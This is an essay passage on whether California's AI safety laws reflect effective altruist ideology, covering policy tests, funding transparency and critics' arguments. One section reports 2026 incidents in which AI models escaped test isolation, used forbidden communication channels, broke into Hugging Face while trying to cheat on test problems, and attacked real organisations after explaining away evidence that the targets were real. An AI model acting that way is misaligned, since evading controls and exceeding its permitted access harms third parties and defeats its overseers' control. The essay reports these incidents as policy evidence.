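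Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging policies by whether they would do some good even if AI risk turned out to be negligible. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, reaches much the same position from the other side of the debate. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, he looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, from many points of view.

The laws that passed do fairly well on this test, because someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy may still want whistleblower protections and reports of serious accidents. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, does worse because it would have banned the release of some models. If the risk was small, people who wanted to use those models would have lost something valuable for no benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor use limits on open models as their example of a sacrifice that governments must be able to justify. The charge of ideology was therefore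 stronger against SB 1047 than it is against the laws that replaced it.

### What the 2026 break-ins show

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, the evidence for loss of control over AI was mostly theory and small laboratory examples. There is now evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No human had told them to attack the company. Many were trying to cheat on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

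Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. In July Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

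These events suggest that the danger isn't confined to effective altruist doctrine, because people can recognise them without holding any view about future generations. People with no obvious stake in the movement took the OpenAI incident seriously. MeriTalk reports that Pete Waterman, who directs the federal programme that vets cloud services for security, told a conference that "our world kind of unequivocally changed".

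The OpenAI incident also supports laws that cover the risks of models companies use internally, as California's does. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

There is a good deal that the incidents don't show:

- Neither company reported any deaths or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the incidents fall far short of California's definition of catastrophic risk.
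- The tests ran with weaker safeguards than the companies' public products have. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.
- Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Some of OpenAI's agents did drift from their own tasks to help the group, but this is still a long way from a plan to take over the world.
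- The incidents don't show that a state law would have prevented them. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test computers would have been enough in its own cases.

Mondaq's legal alert *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Narayanan and Kapoor had said this kind of frequency was missing, but it covers only break-ins during hacking exercises, and estimating the probability of catastrophe from it still takes guesswork.

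People drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, thought the attack proved that safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Others took it as a reason to slow down.

### Who changes their mind

People who hold a view dogmatically don't change it when the facts change. There is some evidence that the safety movement is dogmatic by this standard, though it applies equally to the sceptics. Few people in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

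The drafting of a law can also show whether its drafters expect to learn anything. The federal bill that the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024 would have let an official tighten the rules easily but made it hard to loosen them. The magazine Reason rightly objected to this, since new evidence could also show that the rules are too strict. California's SB 53 is better designed because it provides for a yearly review of whether its thresholds still make sense. Its incident reports should also help show whether the worry behind the law was justified.

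The accusers should face the same test. About two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, Trump argued, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones, that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He did not offer an interpretation of the incidents. If ideology means dismissing evidence because of who presents it, his argument is a clearer example than anything in the state laws.

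### Whether the backers' motives matter

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. If a smoke alarm company lobbies for a law requiring alarms in every home, its profit motive doesn't stop the alarms from working, and a legislator can check the fire statistics. Similarly, a sound argument for incident reports remains sound even if the person making it is also concerned about shrimp welfare.

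But if the company is also the only one that has tested the alarms, the legislator has to take its word for the results, so its motives matter. Legislators considering frontier AI bills are often in this position, as Wiener was with the technical detail of SB 1047. A state senator can judge whether whistleblowers deserve protection, but probably not whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold or whether an auditor could spot a dangerous model.

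Malone and Malone describe how money can make this worse without any conspiracy. A few donors pay for the researchers who define a threat, the groups that test for it and the fellowships that train the next experts. These people then cite one another, and their shared belief starts to look like an independent consensus. This argument has some merit, because agreement among ten experts who learned the subject in the same institutions, on the same donors' money, is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

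Malone and Malone's main example is METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, and a critic who searched public records could match only $350,000 of it to a named donor. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Malone and Malone go too far in concluding that money determines the policy, because donors also seek out people who already agree with them. Still, a legislator should know who funds METR before relying on its judgement.

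Someone who sincerely believes AI could cause a catastrophe may overstate a risk in testimony, and a company with a product to sell may understate it. The best protection against both is to hear from experts with different interests. Newsom's panel was a fair attempt at this, since it drew on both critics of SB 1047 and people close to the safety movement.

### How the accused describe themselves

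The accused reject the description of effective altruism as a doctrine about AI. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he wrote that effective altruism is neither AI safety nor longtermism, and that its value lies in asking how best to help others and in the tools it offers for answering that question. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that AI currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development had received much more money for many years. He also admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them.

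Opponents on both the right and the left see effective altruism as something like a creed. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* objects that the movement puts "utility" above duties to family, God and country. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a "totalizing moral structure" that gives the very rich an excuse to pursue wealth and power, though it adds that this is not true of everyone involved. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* stresses that many effective altruists weigh animals' interests against people's.

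Robinson's defence is sound but limited. Someone who gives to malaria charities because they save lives cheaply needn't accept longtermism, so it is wrong to treat the whole movement as one ideology. But the spending on malaria is weak evidence about the reasoning of the people who lobby for AI laws.

Those people describe their work in ordinary political language. Encode calls itself "pro-human pro-AI" and says it fights "to make AI work for the American people". The dangers it lists are bioweapons, harm to children, threats to liberty and AI escaping human control. On its older website, under the name Encode Justice, it presented itself as a movement of 1,000 young people. On its current site, it more candidly describes itself as "a small advocacy team".

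Scott Wisor told the Washington Examiner that Secure AI Project supports legislators of both parties "in protecting children and the public from risks of severe harm". Adam Billen of Encode told the paper that responsible AI was "in everyone's best interest". Neither statement mentions effective altruism or future generations. Critics see that omission as concealment, but advocates who want to persuade people outside the movement have to give reasons those people can share, as Rawls asked citizens to do. The omission would be deceptive only if the groups' private reasons called for something quite different from their public requests. The most likely example is their wish for stricter laws later, which they have been open about.

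### What a fair critic could ask for

The groups could still answer several reasonable questions more fully, and so could the industry.

| What to disclose | Gaps on the safety side | Gaps on the industry side |
|---|---|---|
| Donors and amounts | Encode names institutional funders but gives no amounts; Secure AI Project names none | Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors private |
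| Who proposed and drafted a bill | Secure AI Project has not said which officials approached it first | Google has not said who wrote the exemptions in the chatbot bills |
| Who runs a campaign | A group called Tennesseans for AI Safety belongs to two organisations from elsewhere | Reporters linked anonymous accounts on X to Leading the Future |
| Experts' financial interests | Dan Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan while promoting SB 1047 | Fei-Fei Li did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment when she attacked the bill |

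Donors sometimes publish the amounts that recipients leave out. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a recommended grant of $250,000 for general support, twice the largest gift that the Washington Examiner found in Encode's 2024 filings. The grant was public, but a reader of Encode's donation page would have had to know where to look for it. Encode could list the amounts next to its donors' names.

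FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, discloses more than most. On a page headed *We are committed to transparency*, it posts its tax returns and explains its policy on paid work for companies that build frontier models. Every organisation that gives legislators technical advice should explain its commercial ties this way. Tax returns alone would not satisfy a critic, because the public versions generally leave out donors' names.

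Some donors have good reasons for privacy, including fear of harassment, and the law gives them some protection. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state attorney general. Groups can still publish the names of donors who agree and the share of their budget that comes from those who don't.

Legislatures could also learn a lot without asking for donor lists. A committee could ask anyone who supplies draft wording for a bill for permission to publish it under their name, along with any financial interest they have in the result. The rule would apply equally to Encode, Google and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. It would also provide the evidence that most arguments about who writes state AI laws lack.
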